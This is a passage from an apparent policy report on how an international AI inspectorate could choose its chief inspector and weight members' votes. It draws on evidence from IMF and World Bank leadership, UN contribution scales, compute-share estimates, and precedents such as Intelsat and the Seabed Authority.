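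When the evaluators published their criticisms in 2016, Lagarde called the Fund's role a "qualified success" and maintained that Greece had achieved the key goal of remaining in the euro, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF rebuked over role in troika and its lending to Greece* (2016). That goal mattered more to euro-area governments than to most of the Fund's members. But the Fund under Lagarde put no money into the euro area's third package for Greece, agreed in 2015, because European governments would not grant the debt relief that the Fund's staff considered necessary. A head who only served those governments would probably not have held out for that relief.

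### Do different heads make different decisions?

Copelovitch and Rickard tested whether a head's politics affect the conditions the Fund attaches to its loans. They looked at conditions that affect workers, such as cuts to public wages or pensions and rules that make dismissals easier. They expected left-leaning heads to demand fewer of these conditions.

Their data covered up to 197 loan programmes for 63 countries between 1983 and 2012. They measured a head's politics by the share of left-wing economic positions in his or her former party's last manifesto before the appointment. They then compared loans to the same country under different heads, allowing for its economic situation, its political closeness to the Fund's five largest shareholders and long-term trends.

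Loans agreed under heads with higher left-wing scores had fewer labour conditions. Copelovitch and Rickard put the predicted number at 4.01 for a head with Lagarde's score of 7.23, and 2.48 for one with Camdessus's score of 13.04. These predictions look too high, since the average programme in their data had only 1.04 such conditions. They may be logarithms reported as counts. The model's coefficient of −0.263 applies to the logarithm of the count, and

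0.263 × (13.04 − 7.23) = 1.53 = 4.01 − 2.48.

If that is what happened, the model implies a fall of about 78%, where the reported figures suggest 38%.

An effect that large should make us cautious. The main estimate uses 151 programmes, but only six people headed the Fund during those thirty years, so anything else that changed from one head to the next could look like an effect of ideology. The measure of ideology is also rough, since Rodrigo de Rato, a Spanish conservative, has the highest left-wing score.

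Greece's 2010 IMF programme, under Strauss-Kahn, a Socialist, had four labour conditions, none of them binding. Its 2012 programme, under Lagarde, a conservative, had eleven, and labour conditions made up 41% of the programme's binding conditions. The change of head may explain the difference, but Greece's first programme had also failed by then, which could have led any head to demand more.

Copelovitch and Rickard considered whether heads merely reflect the governments that select them. They found that when the five largest shareholders had more right-wing governments, the Fund tended to get a less left-wing head. They then used those governments' politics, along with other factors such as whether the previous head was French, to predict each head's ideology. The predicted ideology was still associated with loan conditions. This method assumes that the governments' politics affect loans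 only through the choice of head. But governments also instruct their directors on the board, so some of the apparent effect of the head may come from those instructions.

Copelovitch and Rickard are cautious about cause and effect. Their results moderately support the premise that heads can change decisions, but don't show that heads use this power for the states that chose them, because a head who dislikes cutting pensions isn't favouring any particular state.

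### Influence without control of the head

Besides choosing the head, powerful members can influence an institution through their board seats, their funding, their citizens on the staff, and their officials' frequent talks with management. If these channels matter most, replacing a friendly head with a neutral one would change little.

The Fund offers good evidence for this objection, because its head has always been European and yet its loans seem to follow American interests. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland examined up to 314 Fund arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, comparing countries that held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council with countries that didn't. These seats rotate, so a country's turn has little to do with its economic needs, but its vote matters more to the United States and other large powers while it holds the seat. Temporary members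 received about 30% fewer loan conditions. If large shareholders were trading softer terms for votes, as the three concluded, the United States took part without an American in charge.

Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, looked for the same favouritism at the World Bank. In their main analysis, they counted the reforms that countries had to complete before receiving each of 595 loans from 2005 to 2018. They measured a country's closeness to the United States by how it voted in the UN General Assembly.

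Countries that voted less like the United States than they usually did had to make more reforms, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in voting distance from the United States went with about 5% more conditions. The Bank aimed for seven or eight conditions per loan after 2012, so this is less than half a condition. The most distant voting position in the data went with about 30% more conditions than the closest, or two to three more, and these covered roughly 60% more policy areas. When Clark and Dolan dropped every loan with missing data, which removed over 40% of the sample, only the result for policy areas remained statistically significant.

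Temporary membership of the Security Council made no difference at the Bank, and neither did the amount of American aid a country received. Officials Clark and Dolan interviewed could not recall any government asking the Bank to soften a loan. Clark and Dolan concluded that staff favour America's friends without being told to. Some may want to please the largest funder, and others may see the world as American officials do. The latter would not be surprising, since a quarter of the staff were US citizens in 2006–2015 and the next largest nationality, Indian, made up only 6%.

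American law provides one route for this influence by requiring the US director to oppose certain kinds of loan. The director's vote can't block a loan on its own, but according to a legal study cited by Clark and Dolan, it has affected which loans the Bank's management puts forward.

Companies may have influence too. Malik and Stone, in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending*, found that when large multinational firms were contractors on a project or had invested in the country, the Bank was more likely to release money that the project's performance did not justify.

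None of these studies can show what a non-American President would do, because under the convention no non-American has led the Bank for more than a few weeks. American money, staff and leadership have always been present together at the Bank, so statistics from the Bank alone can't separate their effects.

### What a head can still change

However, much of the other influence passes through people and documents that the head controls. If staff tend to favour America's friends, it matters who hires and promotes them. Lang (2024) argues in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* that the policies of such organisations can vary with the ideology of the official who designs them. The head has more say than anyone over who those officials are.

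Soon after he arrived, Strauss-Kahn used this power to have Olivier Blanchard, who shared his view that governments should spend more in a recession, appointed as the Fund's chief economist. Department heads, who choose the teams that negotiate loans, also report to the Managing Director. Copelovitch and Rickard argue that staff who want promotion try to anticipate what management would like, so a head can affect a loan without discussing it.

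A head can also resist a powerful member. Woods thinks a good head keeps powerful members engaged but restrains them, often by quietly organising coalitions of weaker states. She credits Georgieva with persuading many countries to let the Fund consider climate risks while the United States wanted it to do less on climate.

The head's freedom to appoint is limited, though, because the US Treasury nominates the Fund's second-in-command. According to Peretz, the Treasury seems to have offered the head a choice of candidates for two of the three appointments before 2008, and it presented a single name for another.

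How much a neutral head can change probably also depends on whether the large members agree. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter et al., 2025) notes that many researchers expect powerful members' influence to depend on their number and how similar their interests are. On Greece, members with most of the votes wanted the same thing, which left Strauss-Kahn little room to act. When the large members are divided, as they were over Georgieva, a head can find allies.

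This evidence suggests that choosing the head adds to powerful members' influence but is seldom its main source. At a lending institution, a neutral head would probably make more difference to how openly the board decides than to whether a large member's ally gets a loan.

### Why the head matters more in an inspectorate

The board of an AI inspectorate might have less control over its head. The Fund can't lend without the board's approval, so even in the Greek case the directors had a proposal they could legally reject. If a chief inspector decides not to investigate a data centre, the board may have nothing to vote on and may never learn that there was anything to investigate.

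How much this matters depends on which decisions the treaty leaves to the head:

| Decision | What a head who favours a state could do | What could limit the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening an inspection | Treat a warning sign as too weak to act on | Other members can demand an inspection |
| Choosing the inspectors | Send a team without the right expertise | A separate body approves the teams |
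| Judging the evidence | Describe a breach as a technical misunderstanding | Inspectors can record their disagreement |
| Reporting a breach | Delay the report, or leave out the worst finding | The treaty sets a deadline and requires the full findings |

The decisions to open an inspection and to report a breach would matter most, because everything else depends on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a partial safeguard. Under its statute, inspectors report any violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the board, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence amounts to a violation.

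Secrecy would make control of information more valuable to the head of an AI inspectorate. During the Greek negotiations, directors from whom management withheld information could still read about the talks in the newspapers. Evidence about the training of an advanced AI model would mostly come from the company and state under inspection, and other members would have little to compare it with unless their own intelligence services had found something.

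Small biases would also do more harm at an inspectorate than at the Bank. If the Bank asks a friendly country for one reform too few, the loan may still achieve most of its aims. An inspectorate would have only a handful of states with the most advanced AI to check, and failing to inspect one important site could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

These states would not need a loyal chief inspector, because a government that wants to hide a breach only needs the inspectorate to do nothing, whereas one that wants a loan for an ally needs the Fund to act. They might only have to veto candidates with a reputation for persistence, or let the head know that an awkward report would rule out a second term. Schweitzer's removal came too late to help the United States, but a similar threat to a chief inspector could work immediately if it persuaded him or her to put off an inspection.

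An inspectorate's mandate would also differ from the Fund's. When the Fund's directors discussed the evaluation of the Greek programme, some wanted procedures to protect the staff's technical analysis from political interference, but many thought political considerations could be useful in designing a programme, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Chairman's Summing Up*. Both views are reasonable for a lender, which needs borrowing governments to carry out its programmes. Politics might reasonably affect how an inspectorate responds to a breach, but not whether it finds that one occurred. Capture would therefore be easier to define at an inspectorate than at the Fund, though no easier to detect.

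The objection that states have other forms of influence would still apply, because a leading AI power could withhold its contribution, place its own experts on the staff, or deny inspectors entry to its data centres. A neutral chief inspector could not force the state to let inspectors in, but could promptly tell every other member that it had refused.

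## Weighting votes by contributions or computing power in an AI inspectorate

A state that turned inspectors away from a data centre would be openly defying the inspectorate. It would rarely need to do so if it had chosen a chief inspector who never requested access. Its ability to choose the chief inspector would depend on how the treaty allocated votes.

No AI inspectorate exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that in April 2026 the international proposals, including one for an agency modelled on the IAEA, were still conceptual or in early negotiation. There seems to be no published proposal to give states votes in proportion to their computing power, so that rule is hypothetical. It would be the closest AI equivalent of the IMF's quotas, and a state with most of the world's AI chips would have an obvious reason to ask for it.

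Suppose every country joins and the members fall into five groups. The first three are the United States, China, and Europe, meaning the EU and Britain voting together. The fourth is made up of nine other states with large AI data centres built or planned: Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, mentions projects in all nine. The fifth group is every other country.

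### Votes by contributions

Members of the United Nations have already agreed on a scale of assessments, which sets the percentage of the regular budget that each of them pays. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly regardless of its percentage, but an inspectorate could use the same percentages as vote shares.

According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*, the scale starts from national income, averaged over three and six years, and then adjusts for debt and low income per head. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that members' shares range from 0.001% to 22%. If votes followed this scale, a member with the smallest share would have one vote for every 22,000 American votes, a much wider gap than the 563 to 1 between the United States and Tuvalu at the Fund.

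For 2025–2027 the United States pays 22.000%, the maximum, and China 20.004%, according to a United Nations table of rates. China's rate rose by 4.75 percentage points at the last revision, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, while Japan's fell to 6.930%. Because the ceiling applies to every member, the United States and China can together hold at most 44% of the votes on this scale as long as it stays at 22%.

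The worked example uses the scale for the UN's regular budget. The result would be different under the UN's peacekeeping scale, on which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay extra. In 2025 the American rate on that scale was 26.16% and the Chinese rate 23.79%, for a total of 49.94% before rounding. The founders of an inspectorate might well choose the peacekeeping scale, since an inspectorate is arguably closer to a security body than to the UN's ordinary work. The United States and China would then need only one more member with about 0.06% of the vote to reach a majority.

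Founders would also have to decide what happens when a member doesn't pay. *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, a newsletter article on UN finances, attributes more than two thirds of all unpaid assessments to the United States. If votes depended on what members were billed, the United States could withhold its money from the inspectorate and keep its 22% of the votes. It would lose votes if they depended on actual payments, but a rich member might then be able to buy influence by paying more than its share.

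### Votes by compute

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

The research group Epoch AI has used customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a report on the same research by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

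Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at roughly 5%. That leaves 13% for all other countries. The example gives 11% to the nine states with large data centres and 2% to the rest.

| Group | Share of UN regular budget (%) | Share of AI compute (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 22 | 72 |
| China | 20 | 10 |
| Europe | 26 | 5 |
| Nine other states with large data centres | 18 | 11 |
| Rest of the world | 14 | 2 |

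Only the American and Chinese figures come directly from the UN's rates and Epoch's estimates. The UN shares of the other three groups are rounded approximations, and the compute shares of the last two are guesses at how the remaining compute is split.

### Who could appoint or block a chief inspector

If every member votes, a candidate needs more than half, two thirds or 85% of all votes, depending on the treaty. A member or group can block a candidate if the other members together cannot reach that threshold.

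| Votes based on | Majority needed | Can appoint alone | Can appoint as a pair | Can block alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions | More than half | Nobody | No pair | Nobody |
| Contributions | Two thirds | Nobody | No pair | Nobody |
| Contributions | 85% | Nobody | No pair | United States, China, and Europe or the nine states if united |
| Compute | More than half | United States | United States with any other group | United States |
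| Compute | Two thirds | United States | United States with any other group | United States |
| Compute | 85% | Nobody | No pair | United States |

If votes are weighted by contributions, no pair holds half of them. The United States and Europe come closest with 48%, almost exactly their share at the IMF in 2011, and counting Norway and Switzerland as part of Europe would bring them to about half. The United States and China together have 42%.

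Since no two groups have a majority, any three do. The rest of the world, with 14% of the votes, is therefore as useful a partner as Europe, with 26%. But this holds only while each group votes together. Europe often does, but a group of more than a hundred countries with no common organisation probably would not. Mayer and Napel's simulations of the Fund's board showed how much a large voter gains when the other votes are scattered.

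If appointing a head required two thirds of the votes, the United States, China and Europe could do it together, with 68%, but no other three groups could. No group could block a candidate alone, but almost any two could, including the United States and China. If the threshold were 85%, the United States and China would each have a veto. No other country would, because Japan, probably the next largest payer, has less than 7%.

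With compute weights, the United States could appoint the chief inspector by itself at either of the two lower thresholds. If the same majority could dismiss the chief inspector, as at the Fund and the Bank, the United States could also do that by itself at any time. Setting aside 5.5% of the votes as basic votes, as the Fund does, would lower the American share only to about 68%, still more than two thirds.

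An 85% threshold would prevent any country from appointing the head alone. Even the United States and China together, with 82% of the votes, would need a few more. The United States would keep its veto, but China, with 10%, would lose the one it had under contribution weights. To block a candidate, China would need partners with more than 5% of the votes.

### Whose chips are they?

Epoch's 72% comes from counting chips by the country they are in. A treaty could instead count them by the nationality of the company that owns them or the company that uses them, and the totals would differ.

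Counting compute by owner gives a similar result for the United States. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the main American cloud companies hold about 16 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 80%.

But some of these companies' chips are abroad. If an American company builds a data centre in Norway, the chips count for Norway by location and for the United States by ownership. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found many such mismatches across the AI industry. Swiss-based companies are linked to nine of the 137 supply chain positions in the report, but only one of those nine is filled on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with companies based there linked to one position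 and four positions filled on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither a head office nor a factory by itself gives a government control, which is a problem for any rule that gives governments votes on the basis of either.

Counting computing power by who uses it would matter most for China. In 2025 Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and trained AI models on rented servers there, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025). If an American company had owned those servers, three countries could have claimed the same chips: Malaysia as the host, the United States as the owner's home country, and China as the user's.

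Nobody knows how much foreign compute Chinese companies rent. The article on cloud renting gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which would add 3 to 45 percentage points to China's vote share if compute were counted by use. The upper figure is only a limit on what is possible. Still, counting by use, which has the worst data of any method, is the only one that could put the American majority in doubt.

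Even the owner of computing power is sometimes unclear. In *Covert Compute*, an investigation for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced the corporate structure behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny. An inspectorate that weighted votes by ownership would have to settle cases like this before it could hold a vote.

The unit of measurement matters too. These are published estimates of China's share:

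| What is counted | China's share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of chips acquired since 2022 | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Number of AI chips | about 18% | 何 |
| Electrical power of AI data centres | 11.5% | Europe 2031 |
| H100-equivalents | about 5% | Europe 2031 |
| Performance of known large clusters, May 2025 | 15% | Epoch AI |

China's share looks larger when analysts count chips or electricity rather than computing power, because its chips are slower on average and use more power for the same work. If decisions required 85% of the vote, China would have a veto if the treaty counted chips but not if it counted computing power. Negotiators would know this when they argued over the technical definition.

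Any definition would also need updating as the technology changed. Peak speed leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Changing the unit from ordinary computing capacity to capacity for running agents would move votes towards countries with newer chips, and those countries would probably propose the change.

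### Measuring the votes

A finance ministry can calculate its country's UN contribution from published income statistics. If votes were weighted by computing power, the inspectorate itself would probably have to supply the figures, since nobody else would have access to enough data centres. The chief inspector would then be in charge of the measurements that determine how many votes each member has on renewing the chief inspector's own term.

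Experts disagree about how hard it would be to measure and verify computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, considered it easy to measure, report and verify. AI chips are physical objects, large data centres use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The paper describes an international registry of AI chips as one option. Ansari is more doubtful, pointing out that EU and American rules based on compute, like Britain's voluntary system, have relied on companies' own figures, with no independent way to check them.

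The two views are partly about different things. Ansari is mostly concerned with checking what chips are used for, which may require built-in meters. He cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Weighting votes would only require knowing how many chips there are and where they are, which is easier. Factories could report each chip they ship, and inspectors could confirm where it went.

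The count would go wrong at the second step, because inspectors who visited only the largest sites would miss most of the chips. In July 2026, Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, finished or under construction. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that their capacity was equivalent to only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

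Some owners also want their chips to stay hidden. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Trade records also suggest smuggling. In those two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

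With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's range corresponds to 1.5% to 8% of all votes. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures it uses for Chinese compute as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

Weighting votes by computing power would give states a reason to declare their chips, since hidden chips would earn no votes, but the extra votes would often be worthless. If China declared the middle estimate of 660,000 chips, and none of them were in the original count, its share would rise from 10% to about 13%. That is not enough for a veto even at the 85% threshold, and at the lower thresholds the United States would still decide alone. A government that wanted to keep a data centre secret would therefore lose little by forgoing the votes.

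Other states would instead be tempted to overstate their computing power. They could keep obsolete chips plugged in, or count broken ones. Inspectors would have to spend some of their time checking that declared data centres worked, leaving less time to look for undeclared ones.

Honest mistakes could also change who controls the inspectorate. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its world total by about 5%. Suppose a member has 48% of the votes, and the inspectorate then corrects a similar error in the other members' figures, which cuts the total by 5%. The member's share rises to 48 ÷ 0.95 = 50.5%, so it gains a majority without adding any chips. If the inspectorate had just chosen its head on the old figures, it would face demands to vote again.

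### Building chips to gain votes

If votes were weighted by contributions, a member that paid more to gain votes would at least be funding the inspectorate, whereas weighting by computing power would give a member more votes for building more of the computing power that the inspectorate has to inspect.

The cost of a larger share is easy to work out. If a member has *c* H100-equivalents out of a world total of *T*, and nobody else builds anything, then to reach a share *s* it must add

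x = (s × T − c) / (1 − s).

With 10% of a world total of 20 million AI chips, China would have 2 million. To reach 15%, it would need (0.15 × 20 − 2) / 0.85, or about 1.2 million more, and slightly more than that for a veto under the 85% rule. At tens of thousands of dollars each, these chips would cost tens of billions of dollars. By comparison, American technology companies alone expected to spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

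Taking the majority away from the United States would be much harder. The United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and the other countries have about 5.6 million, so they would have to add 8.8 million even if the United States built nothing more.

Because all members are adding computing power, one that stopped would quickly lose votes. If the world total grew 2.6-fold in a year, a member that added nothing would see its share fall from 10% to below 4%. The UN revises its scale of assessments every three years, which would be far too slow for computing power. Annual revisions would keep the shares accurate, but they would also give every member a yearly reason to build more, under an agreement meant to slow the race for advanced AI.

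Fixing the shares on a set date would remove that yearly incentive, but members would still rush to install chips before then. Those with the most computing power on that date would keep the most votes until the shares were changed. Changing them would be hard, as it has been with the Fund's quotas, because any member with a blocking share can refuse.

Votes would also depend on decisions that the voting governments do not make. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report that Europe's publicly known major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. If Amazon had built that cluster in Portugal, and the treaty counted chips by location, Europe's votes might have more than doubled.

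The United States has more direct influence, because it decides which countries may buy the most advanced American chips. If votes were weighted by computing power, an export licence would also give the buying country more votes. Washington might take longer to approve chip orders from a government that had annoyed it over an inspection, and that government's vote share would fall as other countries received their chips.

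Policy could change the distribution of computing power over several years. Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have a little under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, measured by electrical power. In a more ambitious scenario, Europe triples its share to 15%, mostly by reducing the American share, which would fall to about 60%. The United States could then no longer appoint a chief inspector alone under a two-thirds rule, though it still could under a simple majority rule.

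### Creditors and inspected states

The Fund and the Bank give most votes to countries that provide money and seldom borrow it. The Fund's main borrowers in the euro crisis, Greece, Ireland and Portugal, had hardly any of its votes. Creditors want to be repaid, so they have a selfish reason to favor careful lending. They can have other motives too, as European governments did over Greece, but their interests at least overlap with the Fund's mandate.

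A state has little selfish reason to want careful inspections of its own data centres, yet weighting votes by computing power would give 72% of the votes to the country with the most to inspect. This would be like the IMF allocating votes by how much each country borrowed, so that Greece, Ireland and Portugal could have chosen the Managing Director who negotiated their loans. Creditors would never have accepted that. Countries with few AI chips have similar grounds for objecting to compute weights, because they would be relying on the inspections for their safety.

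Contribution weights reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the two largest contributors are also the two countries with the most compute. Those two would have about 82% of the compute but only 42% of the votes. Most votes would belong to states with little to hide and much to lose if the agreement failed.

The Fund's monitoring of economic policies is closer to inspection, because it also covers the countries with the most votes. But its reports on the American economy are mostly advice based on public figures. If the Fund was too lenient with the United States, outside economists could quickly point it out, whereas nobody outside an AI inspectorate could check its report on a data centre that way.

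An inspected state also differs from a borrower in that it wants others to be treated strictly. The United States and China would each want thorough inspections of the other. A chief inspector who owed the job to one of them might therefore be strict almost everywhere but lenient in that country. This would be harder to notice than general laxity, because the inspectorate would be visibly busy.

### If the United States and China disagree

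If votes were weighted by contributions and a simple majority decided, other countries would settle a disagreement between the United States and China. With Europe's support, the United States would need a little over two more percentage points of the vote, and China a little over four. Without Europe, either would need nearly all the other countries. Both would therefore need a candidate whom third countries liked, and the winner would not owe the job to either power alone. Georgieva kept her post at the IMF in a similar situation in 2021, when the large members disagreed about her.

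With a two-thirds majority, China could block the American candidate if other members holding a little over 13% of the votes joined it, and the United States would need even less support to block the Chinese one. A compromise would be likely, though it might take months. If the required majority were 85%, each could block the other's candidate alone, and the voting rule would not force them to agree.

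Deadlock over choosing a head would do more damage at an inspectorate than at a lender. Without a Managing Director, the IMF's board could still approve loans, as it did under an acting head in 2011. But if only the chief inspector can order inspections, a vacancy would stop them unless the treaty gives a deputy the same power. A government with something to hide might therefore prefer a vacancy to any of the candidates.

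Compute weights would produce no deadlock at the two lower thresholds, because China could not block an appointment. But China would know before signing that the treaty required it to open its most sensitive data centres to inspectors whose chief the United States could appoint and dismiss at will. It would probably refuse to join, and the inspectorate would then have no access to the country that Americans most wanted it to inspect.

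### If they collude

The two powers might also agree to keep the inspectorate weak. Both governments have military projects and company secrets to protect, so both might prefer a cautious chief inspector who gives long notice and asks for little. A secret deal to ignore a particular breach seems unlikely, because they are rivals and each has good reason to want the other inspected.

If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States would need China's help to get such a person only if the threshold were 85%. Together the two would have 82% of the votes, and a few small states could supply the other 3%.

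With contribution weights and a simple majority, the United States and China would together have 42% of the votes, and the other members could outvote them only by voting together. If the others split evenly between two candidates, the one the United States and China supported would get 42% plus half of 58%, or 71%. If countries with more than 16% of all votes abstained, the two would win even with everyone else against them. A government that depended on American chips and Chinese trade might well abstain.

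They could also trade posts, as the United States and European governments have done at the Fund and the Bank. One might take the head's job and the other the deputy's, and they might promise to support each other's choices next time. The arrangement between the United States and Europe survived in 2011, although together they held slightly less than half of the Fund's votes.

A higher threshold would make this kind of collusion easier. It would stop the largest members from imposing a candidate on the smaller ones, but two governments that want a timid inspectorate only need to block candidates. With a two-thirds threshold, their combined 42% of the vote would let them reject every energetic candidate until the others gave up and proposed a harmless one. With an 85% threshold, either government could do this alone.

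## The case for giving the leading AI powers more votes

The best argument for giving the United States and China extra votes is that an inspectorate would have very little to inspect if they stayed out. Both governments would have to sign the treaty, and either could refuse. The vote counts so far, however, are an argument for giving the two countries as little weight as possible.

### What an inspectorate would lose without them

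On Epoch AI's figures, inspectors could visit data centres with at most 28% of the world's AI compute if the United States stayed out, and 18% if China did too.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. An agreement therefore needs both powers from the start and nearly everyone else soon after.

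Unlike smaller countries, the two powers could also inspect each other under a bilateral treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do with their nuclear missiles. Third countries had no vote in those arrangements. If a smaller country holds out for equal votes in an AI inspectorate, Washington and Beijing might sign a treaty of their own and leave it with no vote at all.

There are small signs of interest in such cooperation. *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (TechSpot, 2026) reported an American proposal in September for mutual warnings. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents verification as a way for the two countries to cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors could check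 limits on the most advanced AI. If that is right, the harder problem is getting governments to accept the auditors.

### How powerful states respond to equal votes

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) is a rough survey of the research on voting rules, based partly on conversations with language models. It concludes that weighted voting makes powerful states easier to recruit, but exposes weaker states to exploitation and tends to be associated with lower compliance.

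A powerful state that dislikes equal votes can still join an institution and keep it weak. In the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote, the powerful states made sure that resolutions would not bind them. Western powers also joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, although it gave every member one vote. According to Forethought's overview, they did so because the agreement was mostly a forum for negotiation and members could easily withdraw.

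An AI inspectorate must be able to demand access to data centres, and its members must not be able to leave just before an inspection. The most serious risk of equal votes is probably that the United States and China might accept them only for a chief inspector with hardly any powers.

### Did equal votes keep the United States out of the Seabed Authority?

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and the United States is not a member. According to Forethought's overview, the United States wanted weighted voting in 1994, did not get it, and refused to join. The history is more complicated than that, so this is not a clear case of equal votes driving away a major power.

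The Reagan administration rejected the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that set up the International Seabed Authority. It objected to how the Authority would make decisions, to limits on production, and to rules that would have made mining companies share their technology. A 1994 agreement met most of these objections. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council and divided the council into groups, such as the four largest consumers of the minerals, any of which could block a decision if most of its members opposed it.

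The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. Opponents in the Senate have complained mostly about royalties and American sovereignty. Voting rules contributed to the American refusal in 1982, but they do little to explain why the United States has stayed out since.

American negotiators could win all the votes they asked for in an AI inspectorate and then fail to get the two thirds of senators that a treaty needs. The United States would then remain free to do what the treaty regulates. It is already in that position with deep-sea mining, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, without the International Seabed Authority.

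### Intelsat and a majority that did not last

Intelsat, which ran a worldwide system of communications satellites from 1964, fits the participation argument better. The United States could have built such a system alone, but Forethought's overview reports that it gave up some control in exchange for the good publicity of an international organisation.

The United States gave up little control over Intelsat at first. Votes depended on how much telephone traffic each country had, and the rules for admitting new members kept the American share at 50.5% or more. When members could not agree unanimously on a major decision, such as the budget or a launch, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, which had to include at least some Europeans. After 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without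 Europe. An American company, Comsat, managed the system, so electing an international head was hardly considered.

New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the satellites. Most important decisions then needed two thirds of the votes on the board. Other countries had accepted an American majority for nine years before ending it.

An inspectorate could copy this and let the leading powers' extra votes expire. But nine years is a very long time in AI, and by then the leading powers might refuse to give the votes up. The United States would also have a weaker threat to go it alone than it had in 1964. It could launch satellites then without anybody's permission, but it cannot inspect Chinese data centres without China's consent. China's threat would be weaker for the same reason.

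### What Washington left and kept in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's withdrawals from international institutions are a more recent test of whether a powerful state's decision to stay depends on its voting power. If it does, we would expect the United States to leave institutions where it has one vote among many and stay in those where it has more.

In 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council, according to 凤凰网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026). On 7 January 2026 the president ordered withdrawal from another 66 organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them in full. The table compares some of the institutions on and off these lists.

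| Institution | How members decide | American position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World Health Organization | One vote each | Leaving, announced in 2025 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Consensus | Leaving, ordered in January 2026 |
| Cotton, timber, and lead and zinc organisations | Commodity organisations often weight votes by trade | Leaving, ordered in January 2026 |
| IAEA | One vote each | Not on the January list |
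| IMF and World Bank | Votes weighted by contribution | Not on the January list |
| ITER, a fusion research project | Weighted votes, with unanimity for major decisions | Not on the January list |

The Fund and the Bank fit the expectation, but several other bodies do not. The United States left the climate panel even though it could have blocked any consensus there. The IAEA, where the United States has no more votes than any other board member, is not on the list of withdrawals.

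The official reasons for the US withdrawals were mostly about what the organisations do. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes a fact sheet's criticism of "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". Secretary of State Marco Rubio also called the organisations redundant, mismanaged or ineffective, according to the American Society of International Law. The State Department accused the Human Rights Council of bias and of leniency towards repressive governments, according to UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

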